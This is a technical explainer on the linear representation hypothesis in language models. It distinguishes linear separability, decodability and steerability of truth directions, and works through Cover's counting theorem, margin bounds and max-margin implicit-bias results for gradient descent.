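# Linear separability, linear decodability and steerable directions as distinct claims

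## What are the three claims?

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their activation space. It is a common working assumption in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers use it to read concepts out of language models and to change how the models behave. However, "linearly represented" can mean three different claims. Linear separability means that a flat boundary divides the activations of two classes. Linear decodability means that a linear classifier can predict a concept from activations it was not fitted on. Steerability means that adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the model's behaviour in the intended way.

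### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the vector at every position using the tokens that came before. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or hidden state, written h below. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token by taking the inner product of the final activation with a vector stored for that token. These stored vectors are called the unembedding. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) work mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Each of its activations has 4,096 numbers and is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

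The running example is whether a statement is true. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and "The city of Paris is in Australia" is false. The concept label is y = +1 for a true statement and y = −1 for a false one. The label belongs to the sentence, whether or not any model represents it. Poulis and colleagues take the activation at the full stop, because the model has processed the whole sentence by then. Their city statements come from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Marks and Tegmark looked for a linear representation of truth in three ways: by plotting activations to see whether true and false statements separated, by testing classifiers on new kinds of statement, and by altering activations while the model ran.

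A hyperplane is the high-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. It consists of all points h with w·h + b = 0, where w is a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane and b is a number that shifts it. The sign of w·h + b shows which side of the hyperplane an activation h is on, and a linear probe classifies activations by this sign. To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled sentences, store the activations, and choose w and b so that the sign matches the labels as well as possible, without changing the model. To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations at some layer and let the remaining layers compute from the result. A common choice is the mean difference, for example the average activation on true statements minus the average activation on false ones.

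### The definitions

Linear separability is a property of a set of labelled activations. Activations h₁, …, hₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ are linearly separable if some w and b satisfy

yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b) > 0 for every i.

The product is positive exactly when the sign of w·hᵢ + b agrees with the label, so the condition allows no errors. It concerns a boundary and covers only a finite sample. If one hyperplane separates the sample, slightly tilted copies of it do too, so separability does not single out a direction. One misclassified statement rules out a particular hyperplane, but another might still work. To refute separability itself, one has to find a point that is a weighted average of the activations of true statements and also of false ones, because no point can lie on both sides of a hyperplane. Four statements are enough if the activations of two true ones have the same midpoint as the activations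 of two false ones.

Linear decodability concerns activations that played no part in fitting the probe. Fix a distribution D of labelled inputs, such as all statements that place a city in a country. Fit a linear probe on one sample from D and test it on another. The label is linearly decodable over D if the probe beats chance on the second sample. A usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random new true statement scores higher than a random new false one:

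P(w·h⁺ > w·h⁻) > 1/2.

Linear decodability depends only on how a score ranks the statements. The two classes may overlap a good deal, since an AUROC of 0.6 satisfies the definition if the test sample is large enough to rule out luck. An AUROC that stays at 0.5 no matter how many examples are used for fitting would refute decodability.

A probe with an AUROC well below 0.5 would give good predictions if its sign were reversed. Poulis and colleagues found this with their probes for plain city statements, which were almost perfect on those statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. The researchers suspect that early layers carry surface features of the sentence more than its truth. A claim that truth is linearly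 decodable at layer 7 therefore needs to specify the distribution of statements.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) make this dependence explicit in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* by defining two kinds of decodability. A concept is weakly decodable when a probe works on new data of the kind it was fitted on, and strongly decodable when the same probe stays accurate after a change to the input that ought to change the label. They studied a model that controls a robot and probed it for how much of a task remains. A probe on the first language-model layer predicted this very well (R² = 0.95), but its output hardly changed when they switched the instruction from putting a pear on a plate to putting an apple there. The probe had probably relied on the camera images alone. The definition of decodability used here corresponds to their weak version.

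"Better than chance" also needs a sensible baseline, since the words of a sentence may be enough to predict the label without using the model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with classifiers that receive only short runs of the text. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, these text classifiers predict truth with accuracy close to 0.5. When fitted on city statements and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, they scored 0.50, while probes on two sizes of Llama 2 scored 0.96 and 0.99. This is good evidence that the probes use information beyond the wording. The evidence is weaker for probes fitted on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", where the text classifiers scored 0.00 and the probe on the smaller model reached only 0.07.

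Steerability concerns an intervention. Researchers pick a layer, a vector v and a strength α, and replace h by

h′ = h + αv

while the model runs. Let s be a score for some named behaviour, for example how much more probable the model makes the word "TRUE" than "FALSE" when asked about a statement. The behaviour is steerable along v if the average of s over a set of prompts moves in the intended direction as α increases through a stated range. The claim should come with a side effect, the change in unrelated behaviour at the same strength, because a strong enough push can shift a score simply by wrecking the output. The object is a displacement, so its length and sign both matter. A flat or reversed response refutes the claim, and so does a random vector of equal length that works just as well. But failure along one vector says nothing about the others.

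In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) applied such a definition to 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. They computed a mean-difference vector for each behaviour and accepted it only if steering significantly shifted that behaviour's own score in the expected direction. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 vectors passed, depending on the model. The researchers classed the remaining behaviours as unsteerable and limited α to the range in which the text did not degenerate. Even so, steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33–50% of the pairs they tested. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions moved the scores by about 0.007.

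*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures side effects as the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score on the same prompts. Across the adjustable methods compared on two Gemma 2 models, the intended effect and the side effects generally grew together as the steering strength α increased. A reported steering success therefore means little without the α used and the side effects at that α. The paper also includes a useful control, which shuffles the examples between the two classes before computing the mean difference, so that the procedure stays the same but the classes no longer differ systematically in the concept.

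One of the methods in that comparison adds the weights of a linear probe to the activations as a steering vector. This is computationally possible because the probe weights w and the steering vector v are both lists of 4,096 numbers, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different kinds of mathematical object. Suppose we rewrite all activations in new units so that the first coordinate becomes ten times larger. A displacement along that coordinate also becomes ten times larger, but the probe's weight on it must shrink to a tenth to keep the scores the same. In general, if h becomes Ah for an invertible matrix A, then v becomes Av while w becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for converting probes into displacements that respects all such changes of coordinates is the one that sends every probe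 to zero. A useful conversion therefore requires choosing an inner product, which defines length and angle. When we add w to the activations, we implicitly choose one, and we need experiments to find out whether it was a good choice.

### Which claims follow from which

| Starting point | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hyperplane separates the whole distribution | Decodability on that distribution | Yes | The hyperplane is an error-free classifier, and a separating probe fitted on enough examples makes few errors |
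| A hyperplane separates a finite sample | Decodability | Not necessarily | With many dimensions and few examples, a hyperplane can match arbitrary labels |
| Decodability | Separability | No | A probe can beat chance although the classes overlap |
| Separability or decodability | Steerability | No | The layers that follow may make no use of the direction |
| Steerability | Decodability | No | A vector can set off a behaviour at a layer whose activations do not yet carry the label |

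Decodability does not imply steerability. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places the two on different rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. A probe provides evidence of association, meaning that activations and labels vary together, while steering provides evidence about an intervention, meaning that changing the activation changes the output. The paper uses the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. An accurate probe for refusal at some layer is compatible with that layer causing the refusal, but equally compatible with an earlier layer encoding some other concept that influences both the probed activations and the refusal. Steering evidence is also limited, because a vector that induces refusal on the tested prompts may not be the mechanism by which the model normally refuses.

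Marks and Tegmark found that probes with similar accuracy can differ widely in how well their directions steer a model. They fitted probes on statements about cities by logistic regression and by mean difference, then used each probe's direction to try to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements about Spanish words as true. The two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 for steering and the mean difference direction scored 0.77. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

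In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) isolated a direction that carries information about truth across many domains, from definitions to fiction. Steering along it had the opposite of the intended effect, slightly reducing a model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones (by 0.07 in log-probability, on average), while directions specific to one domain increased it by 0.05. These effects are small, and the test contained only factual questions, which may have favoured the domain-specific directions. They are still evidence against assuming that the direction readable across the most domains is the best one for steering.

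In the robot experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues moved the activation by c·w/‖w‖², which raises the probe's score w·h + b by exactly c. The score would rise even if the direction had no effect on the model's later computation, so a probe at the edited layer cannot confirm that steering worked. That evidence has to come from later layers or the model's output. When they injected a fifth of the task's length as extra progress, neither the probes at later layers nor the robot's actions responded as they should have. This rules out steering along that probe's direction at that layer, but other vectors and layers remain untested.

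A thought experiment shows that steering can also work without decoding. Suppose an early layer has not yet combined "Paris" with "Australia", so no probe there can tell whether the statement is true. Adding a vector at that layer may still make the model more likely to output "TRUE". *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports something similar for function vectors, which induce a task when added to a model's activations. These vectors changed behaviour at layers where the answer could not be decoded with the model's own unembedding. However, that test is narrower than fitting a probe, and five out of ten such cases were decodable with a small nonlinear probe.

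### How one phrase came to cover all three

Linear structure in language models first drew wide attention through displacements between word vectors. In vectors from 2013, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The name "linear representation hypothesis" came into common use later. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched Google Scholar for papers that use the phrase. They found five up to the end of 2022, some about unrelated ideas in psychology, then 11 new ones in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They trace the rise to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues on how networks pack many features into few dimensions. Following that paper, they define the hypothesis as the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. This definition doesn't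 specify whether to measure along the direction or move along it.

Lee and colleagues sort the papers into eight types by the role the hypothesis plays in them. Some papers support it with theory, some offer examples or counterexamples, and others ask when it holds, test it statistically or criticise its limits. A few assume it to prove something else. Papers of the last type use it as a methodological assumption to justify linear tools: probes, steering vectors, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of directions. This type is by far the largest, with nearly forty papers, about as many as the other seven put together. Only two papers are listed under statistical testing.

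A phrase that began as a description of findings is now mostly used to justify methods, so evidence for one claim ends up being used to support another. For example, researchers take a probing result for sentiment in a middle layer as a reason to expect that a vector will steer refusal elsewhere. Lee and colleagues object that evidence about one feature or layer does not carry over to another. If the hypothesis fails in a given case, the measurements made with linear tools still stand, but the reason for choosing those tools is weaker, particularly if nobody tried a nonlinear alternative.

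Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls the linear representation hypothesis "the basis for steering vectors" and lists progressively stronger meanings that "linear direction" might have. The weakest is that a feature correlates, in some contexts, with position along the direction, which a probe can establish. Predictable steering also requires the feature to change steadily along the direction, and steering without side effects requires the directions of other features to be orthogonal to it. Braun regards these as idealised conditions that real models only partly meet.

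A further ambiguity concerns how features are stored. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility and observe that the two "have often been treated as equivalent". Under linear representation the activation is a sum,

h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its vector. Under linear accessibility there is also a probe vector bᵢ for each feature such that bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ. Putting the sum into the probe gives bᵢ·h = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + … + zₘ(bᵢ·aₘ), so the reading is clean only if bᵢ is nearly orthogonal to the vectors of the other features. That takes room. If at most k of the m features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions. A linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k). A network could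 therefore store its features as a perfectly linear sum and still leave some of them out of reach of any linear probe. And although adding aᵢ to such an activation raises zᵢ by definition, the behaviour changes only if later layers respond to zᵢ.

In 2024 Kiho Park and colleagues distinguished three notions of linearity (subspace, measurement and intervention) and related them through a special inner product. Lee and colleagues add linear separability as a fourth, because the usual probe learns its direction and threshold from labelled examples and fits none of the three. Their formula requires a hyperplane that separates "queen" from "king". Some hyperplane separates any two distinct points, so the condition becomes restrictive only as more examples are added.

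Lee and colleagues define two properties for a fixed model, layer, feature and input distribution. "Representation formation" holds if some linear function of the activations predicts the feature with an expected loss of at most ε. "Representation use" holds if a specified intervention on the activations produces the corresponding change in the output. Formation is essentially decodability with a stated tolerance. If the loss counts errors and ε is zero, it amounts to separability of the whole distribution, except for cases of probability zero. Use is close to steerability but stricter, since it is defined only for features that already meet the formation criterion. Their definition excludes a vector that steers a model at a layer where no linear probe can decode the concept, which is a good reason to define steerability without reference to probes.

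## When is linear separability informative?

A hyperplane that perfectly separates 2,000 labelled activations in 4,096 dimensions is no evidence that the model represents the labelled concept, because some hyperplane would separate them equally well if the labels were random. Separability becomes informative when the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions, or when the hyperplane leaves a wide gap between the classes.

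### Counting the separable labellings

There are 2^N ways to give N activations yes-or-no labels. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, used a count of how many of these labellings a hyperplane through the origin can separate. The count requires general position, which means that any d or fewer of the activations are linearly independent, where d is the number of dimensions. The number of separable labellings is then

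S(N, d) = 2·Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} C(N−1, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For three points in the plane this gives 2·(1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings, and for four points 8 of the 16. Apart from general position, it makes no difference where the points lie.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. When a new point is added to N old ones, every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way, since the new point falls on some side of the hyperplane. It extends in both ways if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for S(N, d−1) of the labellings. Therefore S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly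 from a single point, which has two labellings, gives the formula.

Dividing by 2^N gives the fraction of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N ≤ d, there are at most d − 1 tosses, so every labelling is separable. When N = 2d, getting at most d − 1 heads is as likely as getting at least d, so half of the labellings are separable. Cover called 2d the natural separating capacity of a hyperplane. In high dimensions, the fraction drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around this point. With d = 4,096, fewer than one labelling in a trillion is inseparable at N = 7,500, and fewer than one in a trillion is separable at N = 9,000.

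The opening example is far below that threshold. Any vector w with w·hᵢ = yᵢ for every i separates the 2,000 activations. Finding one means solving 2,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns, or 4,097 with a threshold b. If the activations are linearly independent, a solution exists for any labels. A hyperplane can therefore separate the even-numbered lines of the data file from the odd-numbered ones, just as one can separate the true statements from the false ones.

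Real activations can violate general position. For example, before the first layer of a Llama model, the full stop has the same vector in every sentence, so no hyperplane can separate sentences by that vector. If the activations span only r dimensions, r replaces d in the count. But activations that are only nearly dependent still count as independent, and a hyperplane can then separate them by tiny differences.

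### A sample and the distribution behind it

A linearly separable sample can leave the classification of new points completely undetermined. In an earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), Cover called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that separate the sample can assign it to different classes. With fewer than d examples, every new point in general position is ambiguous, because the enlarged sample is separable with either label. Ambiguity falls slowly as examples are added. Cover's formula implies that in high dimensions about half of new points are still ambiguous at N = 3d, even if we consider only separable labellings. The calculation treats all those labellings as equally likely. Cover deliberately left out the clustering of similar examples and the tendency of training algorithms to place the boundary midway between the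 classes, both of which can make prediction much easier.

A sample from two overlapping classes can be linearly separable even when the population is not. Suppose the activations of true and false statements follow normal distributions centred on μ and −μ respectively, with variance 1 in every direction, where μ has length 1. Each class has some probability on both sides of every hyperplane, so no hyperplane separates the population. The best one, perpendicular to μ, misclassifies 16% of statements. Its score has an AUROC of 0.92, so truth is clearly decodable. Yet in 4,096 dimensions, any sample of 50 or 2,000 statements is linearly separable.

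A probe fitted on a perfectly separable sample can still predict poorly. A probe that uses the mean difference and a threshold at zero would classify about 72% of new statements correctly after 2,000 balanced examples, about 54% after 50, and 50% with coin-flip labels, although all three samples are perfectly separable.

Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, work out when a perfect fit to overlapping classes still predicts well. They study the max-margin hyperplane, which is also the one that gradient descent on logistic regression approaches. For noise of equal variance in all directions, they bound its error on new data by

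exp(−c·N‖μ‖⁴ / (N‖μ‖² + d)),

where c is an unspecified constant. When the signal is weak, the bound becomes small only once ‖μ‖⁴ is well above d/N. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for normal distributions, so this requirement is real. The theorem needs d to be at least of the order of N², which in 4,096 dimensions limits it to several dozen examples. Within that range every sample is separable, and the quality of the predictions depends on the distance between the class means.

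Linear separability is easier to disprove than to confirm. If no hyperplane separates the sample, none separates the population without error. But if a fixed hyperplane makes no errors on 1,000 new examples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 0.3%. No finite test can show that the error rate is exactly zero.

### What a margin adds

Let w have length 1, and consider hyperplanes through the origin. The margin is γ = min yᵢ(w·hᵢ), the distance from the hyperplane to the closest activation. Let R be the length of the longest activation. The ratio γ/R measures the margin relative to the scale of the activations, and it limits how hard the labelling is to learn.

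The oldest result of this kind concerns the perceptron, a learning algorithm from the 1950s. It starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples one at a time, adding yᵢhᵢ to w whenever it misclassifies one. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a version of Albert Novikoff's 1962 proof that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. If v is the unit normal vector of a hyperplane with margin γ, each mistake increases w·v by at least γ, so after M mistakes w has length at least Mγ. Each mistake also increases the squared length of w by at most R², because yᵢ(w·hᵢ) ≤ 0 for a misclassified example, so w has length at most R√M. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)². This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so with a margin of 0.3R the perceptron makes at most 11 mistakes whether the activations have 40 dimensions or 4,096.

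A limit on mistakes during training also limits errors on new data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents an argument for this that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1974. It starts with N + 1 examples from a distribution that has a perfect separator. One is set aside at random, and the perceptron is run on the others until it makes no more mistakes. If a run on all N + 1 would never have made a mistake on the missing example, leaving it out doesn't change the final classifier, which therefore classifies it correctly. At most (R/γ)² examples can cause mistakes, so the chance that the missing example is one of them is at most (R/γ)²/(N + 1), averaged over samples. The textbook also counts correct predictions too close to the boundary as mistakes, which changes the constant. For a margin γ of 0.3R and 2,000 examples, the simple version gives an average error of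 at most about 0.6%.

*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves a bound that does not assume the population is separable and holds for all hyperplanes at once, however they were found. If a hyperplane separates the sample with margin γ, its error on new data is, with high probability, at most of the order of R²/(γ²N) times a logarithmic factor, plus a small term that depends on how high that probability is. The bound also covers hyperplanes that leave some training examples inside the margin or on the wrong side, by adding the fraction of such examples and a further term that grows with that fraction. This is useful when classes overlap, because requiring zero training errors may then force the margin to be very small.

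A natural baseline for γ is R/√N, because N mutually orthogonal activations of length R can be separated with that margin under any labelling. The sum of the vectors yᵢhᵢ has length R√N, so if w is that sum rescaled to length 1, every activation lies at distance R²/(R√N) = R/√N on its correct side. For 100 orthogonal activations this margin is 0.1R, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The perceptron bound at this margin is 100 mistakes on 100 examples, which is no restriction. Larsen and Schalburg's theorem also starts at γ = R/√N.

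Random labels do not get much larger margins under other arrangements of the activations. The margin cannot exceed the length of the average of the vectors yᵢhᵢ. If the labels are coin flips and no activation is longer than R, the root mean square of that length is at most R/√N. A margin of 0.3R on 100 examples is therefore about three times what we could expect from random labels, which is good evidence that the labels follow the geometry of the activations. A margin below R/√N is inconclusive, because classes that overlap but are still decodable can also have a margin that small.

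*Margin in Abstract Spaces* (Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues, 2026) describes the margin condition as a scale-sensitive form of linear independence. Activations are linearly independent if their weighted sum is zero only when every weight is zero. For a hyperplane through the origin to separate them with margin γ under every labelling, they must meet a stronger condition: every weighted sum whose weights have absolute values adding up to 1 must have length at least γ. At most R²/γ² + 1 points (rounded down) in a ball of radius R can be split in every way with margin γ, even in infinitely many dimensions. This result is due to Vladimir Vapnik, and *Learning with Spectral Kernels and Heavy-Tailed Data* (2009) includes a proof. For γ = 0.3R the limit is 12 points.

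A large margin helps learning even without a flat boundary. Ashlagi and colleagues consider classifiers that label a point positive if it is within distance r of some centre and negative if it is more than 3r away, with no points in between. If one such classifier labels two points positive, they are at most 2r apart, so no other classifier of this kind can label one positive and the other negative. This argument uses only distances, so good generalisation from a large margin is weak evidence that a representation is specifically linear.

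An invertible linear change of coordinates preserves separability but can also change the margin. For example, stretching the axis along which two classes differ widens the gap relative to R. If all activations share a large common component, R mostly measures that component, so it is better to subtract the overall mean before computing γ/R.

### Manifold capacity

Another way to avoid the trivial case is to remove dimensions until separation becomes difficult. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) does this with manifold capacity, one of several measures it compares as predictors of steering. Manifold capacity depends on whether a hyperplane still separates the two classes after the activations are projected onto D random directions. If D* is the smallest D for which it does so with high probability, the manifold capacity is 2/D*,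 where 2 is the number of classes.

Suppose there are 1,000 activations in each class. Random labels are separable about half the time in 1,000 dimensions, by Cover's count, so D* is slightly above 1,000 and the capacity is about 0.002. If true and false statements remain separable in 25 random dimensions, the capacity is 0.08, which random labels have practically no chance of reaching. A large margin makes separability in few dimensions more likely. Larsen and Schalburg's proof relies on random projection onto D dimensions approximately preserving inner products, with errors that shrink as D grows, so classes separated by a margin γ usually remain separable once D is a sufficiently large multiple of (R/γ)²·ln N.

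The measure comes from work on perception, where a manifold is the set of all responses to one object or word. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) extends Cover's count from single points to manifolds. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) uses a version in which all points in a manifold share one random label. Capacity is then the number of manifolds divided by the number of dimensions at which half of these labellings are separable. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applies this version to language models, with 20 examples per manifold. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) instead separates one class at a time from all the rest.

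Capacity values are therefore hard to compare across papers. If the grouping into manifolds is arbitrary, 20 examples per manifold give a capacity of about 2/20 = 0.1 under the random-label version. A value of 0.08 would be unremarkable there, but in the two-class example it is forty times the random baseline. Any systematic difference between the classes also affects capacity. If most of the false statements in a dataset contained the word "not", a high capacity might reflect negation more than truth.

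### What to report

A claim of linear separability should come with at least the sample size, the dimension, the margin, a random-label baseline and the held-out error. The sample size should count distinct inputs, since near-copies of a sentence add little. The dimension should be that of the space in which the researcher fitted the hyperplane, after any reduction. The margin should be reported with R and a note on whether the activations were centred. The baseline should show how often the same fitting procedure separates the data after the labels are shuffled, over several shuffles, and with what margin. Research on probes has developed this idea further as control tasks. The held-out error should come with the number of test examples, and the test set should not contain rewordings of sentences used for fitting. A report that says only "the classes are linearly separable in layer 12" is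 uninformative. An informative result would be, for instance, "a hyperplane separates 2,000 statements in 50 dimensions with a margin of 0.1R, separates none of 20 shuffled versions, and misclassifies 12 of 1,000 new statements".

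## What do margin theorems about gradient descent prove?

When two classes are linearly separable, many hyperplanes separate them, and margin theorems identify the one that gradient descent approaches. These theorems assume separability, so they cannot explain why a network would come to represent truth, or any other concept, in a linearly separable way.

### The theorem for linear classifiers

The basic result comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. It concerns a linear classifier that scores an activation h by w·h, without a threshold. The training loss is

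L(w) = Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ(w·hᵢ)),

where ℓ turns each example's score into a penalty. Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that reduces L fastest. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The examples are linearly separable: some w satisfies yᵢ(w·hᵢ) > 0 for every i.
2. The penalty ℓ is smooth and positive, falls steadily towards zero as the score rises, and does not flatten out for very negative scores.
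3. The slope of ℓ shrinks exponentially as the score rises.

The logistic loss ℓ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), the usual choice for classifiers, satisfies the second and third assumptions. Under all three, with a small enough fixed step size and any starting point, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ(ŵ·hᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i, known as the hard-margin solution. It points in the max-margin direction, and its length is 1/γ, where γ is the margin. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The first term therefore dominates, so the direction w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

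The proof begins by showing that the loss has no finite minimum. Take any separating vector v. Its inner product with the gradient of L is

Σᵢ ℓ′(yᵢ(w·hᵢ))·yᵢ(v·hᵢ).

Every term is negative, because ℓ always slopes downwards and v classifies every example correctly. The gradient is therefore nonzero at every finite w. But gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero. This can happen only if every score yᵢ(w·hᵢ) grows without limit, which requires the length of w to do the same.

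The next step is to show that the examples closest to the hyperplane determine the direction of w. With the penalty e^(−u), each example pulls w towards yᵢhᵢ with strength e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ)). If w has length 10, an example at distance 1 from the hyperplane pulls with strength e^(−10), and one at distance 2 with e^(−20), which is about 22,000 times weaker. This ratio grows without limit as w gets longer, so in the limit only the closest examples, called the support vectors, affect its direction. w then points along a sum of the vectors yᵢhᵢ for the support vectors, with non-negative weights. This is the optimality condition for the max-margin problem, which is convex, so any vector that meets the condition solves it. The full proof also has to show that the direction converges.

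One training example is enough to show where the logarithm comes from. If h = 1 and y = +1, then w is a number, and with very small steps it grows at speed e^(−w). Then w = log(t + c) for some constant c, so the loss e^(−w) is 1/(t + c). In more dimensions the loss also falls as 1/t. The direction converges much more slowly, because ρ(t) stays about the same size while the correct part of w grows only as log t. The error in direction is therefore of order 1/log t for almost all datasets. Halving 1/log t requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion, which cuts the loss by a factor of about a million.

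Soudry and colleagues illustrated this slow improvement with a convolutional network that classified small photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and its validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. But its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because longer weight vectors make a classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes. They also proved that a linear classifier's validation loss must eventually grow at least as fast as log t if the max-margin hyperplane misclassifies at least one validation example. A researcher who stops fitting a probe when the validation loss starts to rise may therefore stop far from the max-margin direction.

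The step size matters less than the original theorem suggests. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that logistic regression on separable data has the same bias at any constant step size, even one so large that the loss goes up and down during training. Normalising the gradient also makes convergence much faster, with an error of order log t/√t after t steps.

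### Why the theorem does not create separability

In this theorem, gradient descent changes w while the activations stay fixed, so training cannot make inseparable activations separable. The theorem also applies when the activations are separable but the labels were assigned by coin flips, as in the previous section. The loss still goes to zero, and w converges in direction to the max-margin separator for those labels.

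The theorem does help explain why a classifier predicts well when the margin is large. As Vardi explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin, so margin bounds like those in the previous section limit its error on new data. But the size of that margin depends on the data.

The theorem's implications for a language model depend on which classifier we apply it to. If we apply it to a probe on frozen activations, it describes the researcher's classifier, which depends on the activations, the labels and the fitting procedure. Even a perfect max-margin probe may rely on features that are only correlated with truth.

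Real probes also often break the theorem's conditions. Researchers commonly add a penalty on ‖w‖², which gives the loss a finite minimiser, generally not in the max-margin direction. Saharon Rosset and colleagues showed in 2004 that the minimiser's direction approaches the max-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. Adding a threshold b changes the result more subtly. If we treat b as the weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, gradient descent approaches the separator with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², whereas the usual max-margin hyperplane has the smallest ‖w‖² alone. The result then depends on where the origin is, which is another reason to report whether the activations were centred.

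When the theorem is applied to the network's own training, it concerns the training labels. For a language model, these are the next tokens in its training text, not labels such as "this statement is true". The theorem also does not apply directly, because the activations change throughout training. Soudry and colleagues identify two exceptions. The theorem applies to the last layer of weights if the activations that feed into it become "fixed and linearly separable" at some point. It also applies to a network in which only one layer of weights changes, if the network's units stop switching on and off and the loss goes to zero. Separability follows in this second case only because the loss could not otherwise reach zero. Yibo Jiang and colleagues use the max-margin theorem to explain how next-token training could produce concept directions, but their explanation needs further assumptions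 about how concepts relate to tokens.

### Data that no hyperplane separates

Real classes often overlap. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) analyzes gradient descent on any dataset, separable or not, by dividing the examples into two groups. An example belongs to the separable group if some vector classifies it correctly and misclassifies no other example, though other examples may lie exactly on the hyperplane. The remaining examples form the second group.

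The weights then follow a line v̄ + rū, with r growing without limit. The unit vector ū is the max-margin direction for the separable group, subject to being perpendicular to every example in the second group. The finite offset v̄ minimises the loss on the second group. If a dataset contains the same statement twice, labelled true once and false once, any vector that gets one copy right gets the other wrong, so both copies are in the second group. If a hyperplane that passes through the duplicated activation can separate the rest of the data, the weights still grow to infinity, but in a direction perpendicular to that activation. A single labelling mistake can therefore change the direction that the probe approaches.

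When the classes overlap throughout the space, the separable group is empty. The weights then converge to a finite vector, the ordinary logistic regression solution, and there is no max-margin direction. This will happen with the two overlapping normal distributions of the previous section once the sample is large enough, although the label is clearly decodable. A concept can therefore be decodable without a max-margin direction, and max-margin theory doesn't apply to a probe fitted on many overlapping examples.

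### Deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which all layers learn at once. They require the network to be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights θ by c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. A network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged) is homogeneous if it has no bias terms or skip connections, and L is then the number of layers. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies its output by 8. To compare networks of different sizes, they divide by this effect of scale and define the normalised margin

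minᵢ yᵢf(xᵢ; θ)/‖θ‖^L,

where f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's output on input xᵢ.

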